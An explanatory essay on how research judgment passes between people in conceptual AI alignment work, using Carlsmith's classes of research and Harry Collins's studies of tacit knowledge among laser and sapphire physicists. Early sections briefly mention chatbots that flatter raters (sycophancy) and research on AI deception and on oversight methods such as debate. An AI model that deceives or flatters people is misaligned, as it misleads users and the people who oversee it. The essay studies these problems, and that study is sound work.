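# How research judgment is passed on in conceptual AI alignment work

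## What conceptual alignment work is and why it depends on judgment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It is hard partly because developers cannot write down everything they want from a system. Instead, they reward behaviour that looks good to them, and the system may learn to look good without doing what they intend. For instance, chatbots that learn from human ratings tend to flatter the raters, a failure called sycophancy. Alignment researchers try to reduce such failures in current systems. Many worry more about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, because people might not notice its failures in time to correct them.

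In much of AI alignment research, as in the rest of computer science, researchers train a model, measure it, change something and measure again. Conceptual alignment work addresses questions about systems that nobody has built, such as whether a given training method would still work on an AI smarter than its supervisors, and what would count as good evidence that it had worked. At present, researchers can do little with such questions except think and argue about them. They rely on a sense of which ideas deserve years of effort and which criticisms are fatal, and it is far from obvious how a newcomer acquires that sense.

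### Three ways of checking research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a useful definition of conceptual work in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which sorts research by the tools people have for evaluating it.

In some areas, researchers can judge results by a number. Carlsmith's standard example is cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better, and nobody has to argue about how to interpret it. Some alignment research also works this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. Benchmarks scored each failure, and the best methods reduced the failures significantly while largely preserving the models' general ability. The full paper, *Automated Researchers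 Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that benchmark scores are only proxies for how a model behaves once people are using it, and that the results may not carry over to open-ended research. Even when a method improves a score, somebody still has to decide whether it was the right score to improve.

Ordinary empirical science is harder to evaluate, because no single number shows biologists or physicists whether an experiment was well designed, whether the interpretation fits the other data, or what to try next. Carlsmith still thinks humanity's record here is fairly good, because experiments keep supplying evidence and mathematics lets people check some claims formally. Research is harder to judge where those aids are weak, as in economics, where researchers often cannot run controlled experiments and have to rely on existing data. Much alignment research is empirical.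 In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network, a researcher may propose that a pattern of internal activity represents a particular concept, then alter the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, is pessimistic about judging alignment research in general but makes an exception for interpretability because he thinks people can see and verify the results.

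Conceptual research relies on thinking and argument because experiments and formal methods don't help much. Researchers come to a view but can never check it against a known answer. Philosophy and futurism are familiar examples. Within alignment, Carlsmith points to early proposals for supervising AI on tasks too hard for humans to check unaided. One of them is debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and the hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. The AI of 2018 was too weak to test the idea seriously, so researchers had to reason about whether debate would work.

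The criterion doesn't depend on how clever or abstract the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual advance, but Carlsmith excludes it because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions. In 1915 general relativity accounted for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Other tests took much longer. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and no instrument detected them until 2015. For Carlsmith, a test counts only if it comes before people need the answer. Research can therefore stop being conceptual once people can test it, as has happened with parts of the work on debate now that language models can argue.

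Alignment research that uses mathematics can still be conceptual. A researcher may prove a theorem about "agents", and others can check the proof line by line, but the proof can't establish whether the formal definition of an agent captures what people mean by the word. Carlsmith suspects that much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to lie in the definitions. If so, people could assess the most important part of that work only by argument.

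### Choosing directions and recognising objections

Research judgment, which researchers also call research taste, is the ability to tell promising directions from poor ones, and valid objections from invalid ones, before results are in. LessWrong's *Research Taste*, a reference page on a forum where alignment researchers publish, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI-written research proposals with the papers human researchers went on to publish, describes taste as judging what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Both definitions cover choosing what to do but leave out the ability to see what is wrong with an idea. Conceptual researchers need that ability at least as much, because they can't rely on a failed experiment to reveal the flaw.

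In 2016 Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, argued in *Prosaic AI Alignment* that neural networks might reach human-level ability without any new insight into how intelligence works, and that alignment researchers should plan mainly for that case. Others expected that AI would first require a theory of intelligence, so they worked on one. Large language models have since borne out Christiano's view, but a young researcher choosing between the two camps in 2016 could judge only by the arguments.

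Researchers also need judgment to decide how much an objection matters, as debate again shows. The mathematical arguments for debate concern equilibrium, the state in which neither debater can do better by changing strategy. Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, points out that a safe equilibrium is useless if practical training never reaches it. Irving, one of Resolution's founders, evidently doesn't think this is fatal, since the organisation treats it as a problem for learning theory to solve. A reply to *PSA*, a June 2026 forum post about how few people work on aligning superintelligence, raised a different objection, that debate only generates rewards and good rewards do not guarantee that a model ends up with good aims. This is correct, but how much it counts against debate depends on whether anyone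 expected debate to solve the whole problem.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Experienced researchers often cannot explain how they make such judgments. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi named this kind of knowledge "tacit knowledge" and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that people pass on through personal contact but that nobody has put, or perhaps could put, into words, formulas or diagrams.

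His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve holds the bicycle up. At speed *v* and angle of lean *θ*, the radius *r* of the curve must satisfy *v*²/*r* = *g* tan *θ*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a given lean, the radius must therefore increase with the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it does not help a beginner stay upright, because nobody can do the calculation while trying to balance. Children learn by riding, usually with an adult holding the saddle.

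Resolution also treats research judgment as tacit knowledge. In May 2026 an AI model disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, and coding agents could by then run experiments largely on their own. Resolution's founders replied that research also requires knowing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They wrote that people acquire this knowledge "through long experience and intensive mentorship", and that the AI models of mid-2026 had less of it than the best human researchers. These claims come from the founders' experience, not from a study. They also leave open whether judgment is hard to write down or researchers just haven't done it yet. A good manual would help only in the second case. The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge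 into kinds along roughly these lines.

### Why missing feedback makes judgment scarce

A researcher who can run fast, cheap experiments can get by with poor judgment, since ten bad ideas take only ten afternoons to test and the eleventh may work. When no test is available, or when one takes years, progress depends much more on choosing well what to pursue.

The same lack of results makes the skill hard to learn. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuitions when their environment is regular enough to predict and they get adequate feedback on their guesses. Chess meets both conditions. Someone judging proposals for aligning a superintelligence gets almost no feedback, and may have few regular patterns to learn from.

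*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) explains why alignment is worse off here than most fields. Researchers want to know whether a powerful AI, once deployed, would do harm that its makers did not intend, but they cannot safely test this by deploying one. Instead they study stand-ins, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the findings imply for the AI they care about. The paper calls this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and that people misjudge in systematic ways. It puts deciding which research directions deserve resources in the same category. On this account, even empirical alignment work rests on judgments that nobody can directly check, so Carlsmith's boundary looks less sharp than his three classes suggest.

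Researchers in other sciences have had time to correct bad judgments. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. The mistake lasted for decades without serious harm, and physicists gave it up after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not have that time, because an overly optimistic verdict could put a dangerous AI into use before anyone finds the mistake. Their paper is mainly about AI systems that do alignment research, but this part of the argument applies just as well to people.

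Alignment researchers often describe their field as pre-paradigmatic, a term that goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. It means that members of a field do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. Physics students absorb those standards from textbook exercises with known answers, but conceptual alignment has no such exercises, and senior researchers still disagree about which existing work is good. Researchers therefore have to rely on other people's opinions to judge their work. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), which announced a training programme at an alignment company, said that the field's main source of feedback is asking other researchers, and that beginners usually do not know any.

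### Who does this work

Published headcounts sort researchers by topic, so the number who do conceptual work has to be inferred. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* put more than 500 full-time staff on iterative alignment, which adjusts current models by optimising their outputs. It put between one and five on brain-like AGI safety, which tries to understand the brain circuits behind human social instincts and adapt them for AI. The reviewers admit that they mostly capture legible work, meaning work that an outsider can easily assess. Conceptual research often isn't legible, so their figures probably understate it.

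*PSA* gives a short list of those working directly on aligning superintelligence: the Alignment Research Center, Resolution (which had just launched under the name Sequent), parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working independently. One reply objected that "a few hundred people" do direct alignment work. But that count includes interpretability and other research on existing models, most of which is empirical by Carlsmith's criterion. The groups on the list don't do purely conceptual work either, since several prove theorems and run experiments.

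Some conceptual work also happens at organisations better known for experiments. Carlsmith's examples include Google DeepMind's 2025 statement of its overall approach to safety. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026), a project of the nonprofit Redwood Research and the AI company Anthropic, describes three benchmarks built to measure how well AI models reason where practical empirical feedback is missing. A reasonable guess is that some dozens of people work mainly on conceptual alignment and many more work on it part-time.

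Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people by mid-2028, and says that no large organisation for alignment theory existed before it. Although it traces research judgment to intensive mentorship, it will for now mostly hire people who have already had that mentorship. It does not currently plan to take on researchers who still need substantial mentorship, and its founders acknowledge that this may reduce those researchers' opportunities.

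### How much of it is still needed

People disagree sharply about how important conceptual alignment research is. Carlsmith has met some who think it is basically the only kind of alignment research that matters, and others who think it is basically irrelevant.

The sceptics can point to how AI developed. One reply to *PSA* argued that companies built very capable systems by trial and error, with a great deal of computing power and only a narrow understanding of the result, and that alignment will advance the same way. On this view, the useful questions are modest, such as whether people can tell from a model's written reasoning that it is misbehaving. Carlsmith also asks how much research that nobody could test went into learning to build rockets or nuclear reactors. Engineers needed deep understanding for both, and they got a lot of it from experiments.

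Defenders answer that engineers can try again after a rocket blows up on the test stand, but they may not get a second attempt with a superintelligence. Another participant in the same discussion conceded that theory without experiments has a poor track record, but preferred it to building the dangerous system to study it. Resolution makes the milder claim that the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to provide confidence before anyone trains a superintelligence.

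Carlsmith expects untestable conceptual work to matter somewhere on the way to superintelligence. But he is cautiously optimistic that experiments will supply most of what is needed for the nearer goal of AI that can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts. He grants that even then someone must combine the evidence into an assessment of risk, which is partly a conceptual task.

Bowkis and colleagues think this last step could go badly wrong. Suppose ten tests each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but it could be close to one in ten if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption. Assessors may not be able to tell which case applies from the test results alone, so they have to judge how much the tests have in common. Carlsmith hopes that humans can do most of the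 conceptual work that remains at that stage. That depends heavily on how far findings about today's models carry over to much stronger ones, which experiments on today's models cannot fully answer.

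## How laboratory skill passes between physicists

Whether a manual could teach research judgment depends on why experts leave so much unsaid. Experimental physics is a convenient field for studying this, because an outsider can often tell whether a learner has acquired a skill by whether the apparatus works. Harry Collins, then a master's student in sociology, began by asking in the early 1970s how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser.

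### Seven laboratories and a laser

The device was the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric pressure") laser. Physicists wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but an electric current through dense gas tends to collapse into an arc instead of energising the gas evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this by using pulses too short for an arc to form, and kept the voltage manageable by sending the current across the laser instead of along it. The laboratory had a working laser in 1968, but military secrecy delayed the announcement until 1970. Anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

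Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how the skill of building a TEA laser reached Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He found them by asking at each laboratory for the names of others. To see whether he had missed any, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country (which turned up three laboratories), checked research grant applications (four) and searched for papers that cited the original articles (one). All were already on his list. He interviewed physicists at each laboratory, usually with a tour of the apparatus, and later visited the five North American laboratories through which the technique had come to Britain.

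Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, but none had got one to work. This was partly because authors deliberately left out details. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. The early authors were mainly claiming priority, so their readers' failures don't show that a full and honest manual would have failed too. Collins found one unusually detailed later article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university group that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct.

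Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or someone moving between the two. Four of the twelve links that Collins mapped involved a longer stay. Collins told the sociologist Marcelo Fetz in *Cracking the Crystal in STS* (2018) that the result was very clean: people whose lasers worked had spent time with others whose lasers worked, and the rest had not.

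Personal contact did not guarantee a working laser, however. Many visitors went home, built a laser that failed and had to go back, because their hosts did not know which features mattered. One builder had four theories of how the device worked, and they all contradicted each other. A British group that entered the field later made what it took to be an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

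The electrodes caused particular trouble. One source laboratory supplied exact equations for their curved shape, known as a Rogowski profile, and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to meet this standard failed. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked well. The equations were correct, but nobody had told the learners that an approximate shape would do. Collins estimated that talking to each other could have saved the British physicists perhaps six months and £2,000.

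Learners could also overlook a detail that mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that a circuit diagram showed a wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode, but not that the wire had to be short. Readers naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Its inductance, or resistance to sudden changes in current, then stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

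Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser. Physicists described two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, a finding that Collins repeated in *Changing Order* (1985). Two failures are not many, but they suggest that a person who has only collected the instructions may be a poor substitute for one who has used them.

Rivalry made this worse. The British laboratories learned mostly from one defence laboratory, which Collins calls "Grimbledon", and hardly at all from each other. Of the fifteen possible pairs among the other six laboratories, eight did not know of each other's work on the laser. Collins told them, but nobody made contact. He later told one laboratory about usable progress at another, and this had no effect either.

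Nearly everyone told Collins that visitors could look around whenever they wanted, and nobody reported an outright refusal. Physicists instead protected themselves by showing only part of the apparatus or by answering questions without volunteering anything. This works well against newcomers, who don't know what to ask. One physicist claimed to have told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Grimbledon could be generous because it was too far ahead of the universities to fear them. Friendship also helped. One North American laboratory got its introduction to the source laboratory through a physicist who had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department there.

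Collins acknowledged the laser was probably an unusually good case for his argument. The field was so new that few physicists had learned the relevant skills during their training, and much of what they needed to know was visible in the equipment. He believed theorists also depend on tacit knowledge, but at the time did not know how to observe it directly.

### Measuring the Q of sapphire

Collins's second case is a measurement of quality factor, or *Q*, that Western physicists failed to repeat for about twenty years. An object's *Q* describes how long it rings after being struck. *Q* = π × *f* × *τ*, where *f* is the frequency of the vibration and *τ* is the time its amplitude takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. Physicists building gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high *Q*, because such mirrors vibrate almost entirely at their own pure tones and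 add little noise at the frequencies of the signals.

Vladimir Braginsky's team at Moscow State University reported that sapphire could reach a *Q* of 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature. At that *Q*, the ringing of a small crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second takes about 53 minutes to fall to 37 per cent. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the result, but until the summer of 1999 none got above about 5 × 10⁷, which corresponds to less than seven minutes. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) draws partly on Collins's own observation of the work to describe how the Glasgow group finally did better.

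To measure how much energy a sapphire crystal loses as it vibrates, the physicist hangs it from a single loop of thread, pumps the air out of the chamber, sets the crystal ringing with an electric field and uses a laser to watch the vibration die away. This is harder than it sounds because energy also escapes wherever the thread rubs against the crystal or the clamp, and the physicist then measures the losses of the whole arrangement rather than those of the sapphire alone.

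In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon afterwards a Russian physicist whom Collins calls "Checkhov" spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high *Q*. Checkhov left behind a piece of sapphire that he believed to be excellent. The Glasgow physicists spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it, but never got a *Q* above about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he looked through the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

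Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal. In mid-June, after another week of work, the group measured a *Q* of more than 10⁸, at least twice the previous Western best. A crystal grown in America gave a similar result, which ruled out the suspicion of some Western physicists that the Russians' success depended on a special Russian material. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

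According to its leader, the Glasgow group mainly learned patience. The physicists used to accept a figure if they got it several times in one morning. Checkhov would go on for days, changing one thing after another by tiny amounts, before he believed he had the best figure the crystal could give. He also made time for more attempts. The group had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each run, and he halved that time by accepting a poorer vacuum until the final measurement.

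The Glasgow physicists had been hanging their crystals from threads about as long as those planned for the real detectors. Checkhov made the threads as short as he could, because a short thread is less likely to vibrate in step with the crystal and draw energy out of it. Braginsky and his colleagues had published a diagram in a 1985 book that showed a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a schematic.

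The book also recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal, but gave no amount. Too much let the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. Checkhov demonstrated two methods. In the first, he greased a thick thread with lard, hung the crystal from it to leave a faint ring of fat, then replaced it with a fine silk thread that sat in the ring. In the second, he ran the fine thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method and found that only some of them had suitable skin, so they began recording in the laboratory notebook whose grease they had used.

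### Five kinds of tacit knowledge

From the sapphire case Collins drew up a list of five kinds of knowledge that pass by personal contact.

Concealed knowledge is knowledge that experts keep to themselves or that journals have no room to print. The laser builders who answered only the questions they were asked were concealing knowledge. Such knowledge would be passed on if experts were more open or journals printed longer papers.

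Mismatched salience arises because any of an indefinite number of features might matter in a difficult experiment, and the expert and learner attend to different ones. The expert doesn't realise that the learner needs telling, and the learner doesn't know what to ask. The length of Checkhov's thread is probably an example. The Glasgow group had chosen a length to suit the future detectors and had no reason to see it as a way to get through more runs.

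Ostensive knowledge is what people can show but cannot adequately describe. Everyone knew that the clamp holding the thread was important, and the Russians had described it, but the Glasgow physicists learned how much care it needed only by watching Checkhov adjust it again and again. Likewise, a Glasgow physicist could see that the band of grease on a crystal was slightly too thin, but had no measurement for it.

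With unrecognised knowledge, the expert does something important and the visitor picks up the habit, but neither realises that it matters. Some early laser builders copied the short wire from an existing design without knowing why it helped.

Uncognised or uncognisable knowledge is the kind people use to form grammatical sentences in their native language without knowing how they do it. Learners get it only through long immersion and unconscious imitation. It has two names because people disagree about whether science will ever explain such abilities. Collins found no case of it passing from the Moscow physicists to the Glasgow ones, since both groups had long ago learned to think like physicists.

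A single skill can belong to more than one category. Collins put the greasing of the thread under mismatched salience, ostensive knowledge and unrecognised knowledge. The categories are still useful to anyone who wants to write down research judgment, because they call for different remedies. A learner can overcome mismatched salience by asking an expert to comment on work in progress, but asking will not reveal something the expert has never noticed.

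A skill that depends on tacit knowledge can become routine in four ways. People may mix, so that tricks, important variables and things best shown by hand become obvious to everyone. The science may improve, and researchers discover what they had been doing right, as with the short wire. Enough people may learn the skill from each other that it becomes common, as a language does, even if nobody works out what they are doing right. Finally, someone may build a device that does the job, so later users no longer need the skill. A newcomer could learn the skill from a text only after the first or second of these had happened.

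### Trust and the difficulty of a skill

The Glasgow physicists believed the Russian result long before they could reproduce it. A few days in Moscow convinced them, although they saw no high *Q* there, and they stayed confident through months of failure and a disappointing crystal. When Collins pressed the group's leader to explain why, he said Checkhov had correctly predicted which changes would improve the measurement and which would make it worse. They had also worked together for about 90 hours in one week, and thought so alike that they hardly needed to speak.

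Collins showed that trust in a result can come before its replication. The physicists kept trying to repeat the sapphire measurement because they already trusted it, and would otherwise have stopped too soon. Collins also pointed out that the same story would count almost as disproof of a paranormal claim. The physicists had other grounds for confidence, though. A high *Q* for sapphire broke no known law, and nearly every mistake in such an experiment makes the figure too low. One case that ended well is also weak evidence of how often this kind of trust misleads people.

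Visits were not strictly necessary either. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently matched the Russian result, using a tungsten wire. Collins accepted that people can reinvent a method or find a new one. He claimed that to copy someone else's method, a learner needs the skill, confidence that the method works and some idea of how hard it is.

Collins proposed that scientists publish a second-order measure of skill, meaning a report of how hard a result was to get and how hard it remains. Readers could use it to judge whether twenty failures were a reason to give up. Without it, they could make the mistake of a beginner who thinks riding a bicycle takes one minute to learn, falls off for five minutes and concludes that it is impossible. In Collins's invented example of such a report, the first success took 17 months and around 165 runs of about a day each.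 New samples now take around seven runs of two hours, with a range from one to 13. Collins conceded that under current conventions, admitting this difficulty would look like weakness, since scientists write as though their work had been effortless.

The idea could apply to arguments as well as experiments. A researcher could report how many versions of an argument failed before one held up, and how often that version still fails when someone else tries to apply it. But this would help only if people could tell which version had actually held up.

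### The experimenters' regress

Collins ran into that problem in 1972, at the end of a 7,000-mile drive around North American laboratories. He had been comparing the laser builders with physicists looking for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that massive objects produce when they accelerate. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland had claimed to detect them, and others disagreed. Somewhere in Nevada, Collins realised that his comparison failed. He could tell who had learned to build a laser by whose laser worked, but nobody could tell him whose gravitational-wave detector worked. About twenty minutes later he saw that the physicists had the same difficulty, and that this was more interesting than his original question.

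He named it the experimenters' regress. It goes in a circle:

1. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look.
2. To find out whether a detector is good, they must see whether it gives the correct result.
3. The correct result is a signal if the waves are there, and no signal if they aren't.
4. To know which, they must find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, which returns them to the first step.

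A physicist who found nothing could say that Weber was wrong, and Weber could reply that the physicist's detector was no good. Repeating the experiment would not settle the dispute, because they disagreed about what counted as a proper repetition.

The laser builders could tell whether they had succeeded because they already agreed on what a working laser should do, and could check it without first settling any disputed theory. A working TEA laser produced an infrared beam strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke. If the wall didn't smoke, people concluded that the builder had not yet acquired the skill, not that TEA lasers were impossible. The sapphire physicists could judge their work almost as easily, since a higher *Q* almost always meant better technique.

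The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin argued that experimenters can escape the circle through calibration, by feeding a known signal into a detector and seeing whether it registers. Collins replied that this helps only if the known signal acts on the detector as the unknown one would, which the two sides may also dispute. Franklin is surely right that calibration often convinces people in practice, but it does so by shifting the disagreement to a question they find easier to agree on.

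In Physics Today, Collins described how such disputes end. Physicists rejected Weber's claim only after persuading each other that he had made mistakes in his statistics and data handling. They rejected cold fusion, the 1989 claim to have produced nuclear fusion in a table-top apparatus, only after agreeing that its two proponents were the wrong sort of scientists for the work. People later remembered that nobody could replicate the results, but that had not been enough at the time. After physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, some critics made similar accusations, but these did not gain acceptance.

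Conceptual alignment researchers face a similar circle, with fewer ways out. They recognise good judgment by the proposals a person favours, but they learn which proposals are good largely by asking people whose judgment they respect. They have no test like the smoking wall, so a learner who finds that a mentor agrees still can't tell from this whether the mentor is right.

### Replication in psychology

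Collins did his early fieldwork half a century ago, mostly among physicists, so scientists may have learned to write better instructions since then. Psychologists have tried hard to do so since the early 2010s, when they found that they could not reproduce a number of well-known results. Many responded by publishing their materials, data and procedures in full.

Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Replication After Collins*, followed 16 Dutch-funded replications in psychology and neighbouring fields. They interviewed all 16 lead researchers and about 20 of their colleagues, and watched the work in six of the projects. Many of the researchers had expected to do little more than follow the original protocol, but found it vague or incomplete. Many had to consult the original authors. "Every time I read it, I read something different," one said. Another thought the original paper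 very well reported, but could not have replicated the analysis without talking to its authors.

Training new experimenters also took more than reading. In one study, a research assistant had to learn to be "strict and cold" enough to put participants under stress. She learned by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants so they would know how it felt. Another researcher told an assistant to practise eye tracking on a roommate until she got a feeling for it.

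The replicators still relied heavily on the written protocols and turned to the authors mainly to fill gaps, whereas the early laser articles often had too little detail to be much help. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues studied people repeating published experiments, not people deciding which experiments were worth doing.

The psychologists had a partial answer to the regress. Before collecting data, many of them registered what they would do and what would count as success, and some asked the original researchers to comment or approve. Most of the arguing about what the results would mean therefore took place before there were any, which makes it harder for either side to explain away an unwelcome outcome. Registration doesn't independently test competence, and one replicator said a failure could still mean either that she had not done exactly what the original team did or that the original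 effect was a fluke. Alignment researchers could borrow the practice by stating in advance which objection, if it held up, would make them abandon a proposal.

### What people could put into words

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because someone is keeping a secret or hasn't noticed what the learner needs to hear. It covers concealed knowledge and mismatched salience from the earlier list. People can put any given piece of it into words once they see the need, though probably not all of it at once.

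Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the limits of human bodies and brains. The usual example is Polanyi's bicycle. A person can't ride by following the rule for balancing, but a robot with quick enough reactions might.

Collective tacit knowledge depends on living among people whose shared judgments shift with the situation. The physician Stephen Henry, who reviewed Collins's book for the Polanyi Society, gave the example of a patient who was satisfied with a doctor because the doctor was kinder than the previous one. The patient could say so, but no formula defines what counts as kindness in a doctor. Collins sees no way to make this kind of knowledge explicit by building step by step on what anyone knows now, though he does not rule out that a genius might find one.

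Collins uses "explicit" broadly, counting knowledge as explicable if people can spell it out at greater length, convert it into another form, build a machine that does the task, or explain the process scientifically. Knowledge that is explicable in one of these ways may not be explicable in the others, and only some of them help a learner.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a 2011 reply to reviewers in the Polanyi Society's journal, Collins reclassified much of the laser builders' knowledge as relational. Much of the skill that had seemed to require a visit could in principle have been put easily into a manual, once somebody knew that it needed stating. Collins added that the three kinds of tacit knowledge usually occur together and feel the same to the person who lacks them. A student who can't see why a mentor rejects an idea therefore can't tell whether the mentor has left out one sentence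 of explanation or is drawing on years spent among other researchers.

Machines have complicated the division since 2010. Henry thought it probably impossible to build a machine that could reliably recognise a rash as it changed shape and moved around the body. Neural networks have since learned to identify skin conditions from photographs, and language models write fluent prose. Both learned from enormous numbers of examples, without anyone writing out the rules and without growing up among people. Collins, who has long studied imitation games that test whether someone can pass as a member of a group, would not call this knowledge, because machines do not share human social life. Still, language models learned from enough text an ability that he placed beyond explicit instruction. That weakens the case that such abilities can pass only through personal contact, although no human student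 could read as much text as a language model is trained on.

### Critics of tacit knowledge

The philosopher Tim Thornton doubts that Collins is always describing knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* (2013), he discusses the laser builders who copied a short wire without knowing that its length mattered. He asks in what sense they had tacit knowledge of the wire if nobody knew anything about it. He also finds it odd that a cyclist's skill should become less tacit because a robot somewhere can ride by a formula. Collins had already argued in 2011 that a person who can ride a bicycle knows how to ride one, and needs no further knowledge of how it is done. This seems an adequate answer about the wire, since those builders did know how to make a laser. But Thornton's point about the robot matters for teaching, because even if an engineer can mechanise a skill, a person may not be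 able to learn it from the engineer's description.

Other critics are wary of how people use the idea of tacit knowledge. In *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, the sociologist Lynch (2013) concentrates on the relational kind, which Collins finds least interesting. He argues that people can use the uncertain line between tacit and explicit knowledge strategically, for instance in labour disputes or to defend a profession's autonomy. Senior researchers also benefit from the belief that nobody can write down their judgment, since it protects them from having to justify that judgment. The belief may still be true, but this is a reason to look for evidence beyond their word.

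Stephen Turner objects to the idea of collective tacit knowledge. Since *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he has argued that nobody has shown how the same hidden thing could get from one head into another. Each learner may instead form their own habits and adjust them until other people stop objecting. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), Turner accuses Collins of confusing "social" with "collective". He argues that the evidence shows people learn by dealing with each other, and that Collins wrongly infers from this that the group as a whole possesses some further knowledge. Collins had defended his view in the 2011 reply by comparing the social with gravity in Newton's physics. Newton could not say what gravity was, but he could see its effects and use it to explain other things.

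The comparison is not very persuasive, because Newton's theory gave precise predictions that rival accounts had to match, and Turner claims to explain the same facts about learning with fewer assumptions. Both men expect learners to need other people, but they disagree about what a learner acquires. If Turner is right, two students of the same mentor may agree on every case they have discussed and still disagree on the next one, because they never acquired the same thing.

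Trevor Pinch (2013), who had written several works with Collins, argues in *Tacit knowledge and realism and constructivism in the writings of Harry Collins* that Collins's two best-known ideas are in tension. In his view, the work on tacit knowledge rests on realism, while the experimenters' regress rests on constructivism, the view that scientists make facts by agreement. To say that a skill has passed from one laboratory to another, Collins has to treat it as a plain fact that the second laboratory's laser works. Yet he treats whether a gravitational-wave detector works as something physicists settle by negotiation. Pinch also questions how well some of Collins's examples support his conclusions.

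Collins can answer that he gave up the stronger form of constructivism in 1981, when, as he told Fetz in their 2018 conversation, he realised he could not prove that scientists construct reality. He has since been a relativist only about method. He thinks a sociologist should study a dispute without assuming that nature determines its outcome. In the sapphire paper he defended switching between levels of analysis, and deliberately took the physicists' successes at face value. This removes the contradiction but limits what the laser and sapphire studies can establish, because in both Collins relied on the physicists' agreement about what counted as success to say who had acquired the skill.

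## How judgment passes between theorists and from teacher to student

The laser builders and sapphire physicists had apparatus that a visitor could look at and touch. Conceptual alignment researchers have little more than documents and conversations, so it isn't obvious that findings about short wires and greased threads apply to them. But Collins wrote in the 1974 laser paper that he meant the case to illustrate the theoretical sciences as well.

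Collins argued that even school algebra rests on rules that nobody states. A pupil solving for *x* must know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print and doesn't change with the day of the week. They must also know that *x* can stand for a different number in the next exercise, and that a capital *X* is sometimes a different symbol and sometimes not. Anyone who tried to complete the list would have to record every use of *x* ever made, and the record still wouldn't show how to use *x* in the next case. Collins thought it sensible to say that Mr Jones taught someone to solve equations in the third week of January 1947, but not that he taught them to use symbols that week.

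Few people would deny that theorists know things they cannot state. But the algebra example is weak evidence about how people learn to choose research problems well, because very few people ever do, whereas nearly every schoolchild learns to use *x*.

### Learning from solved problems

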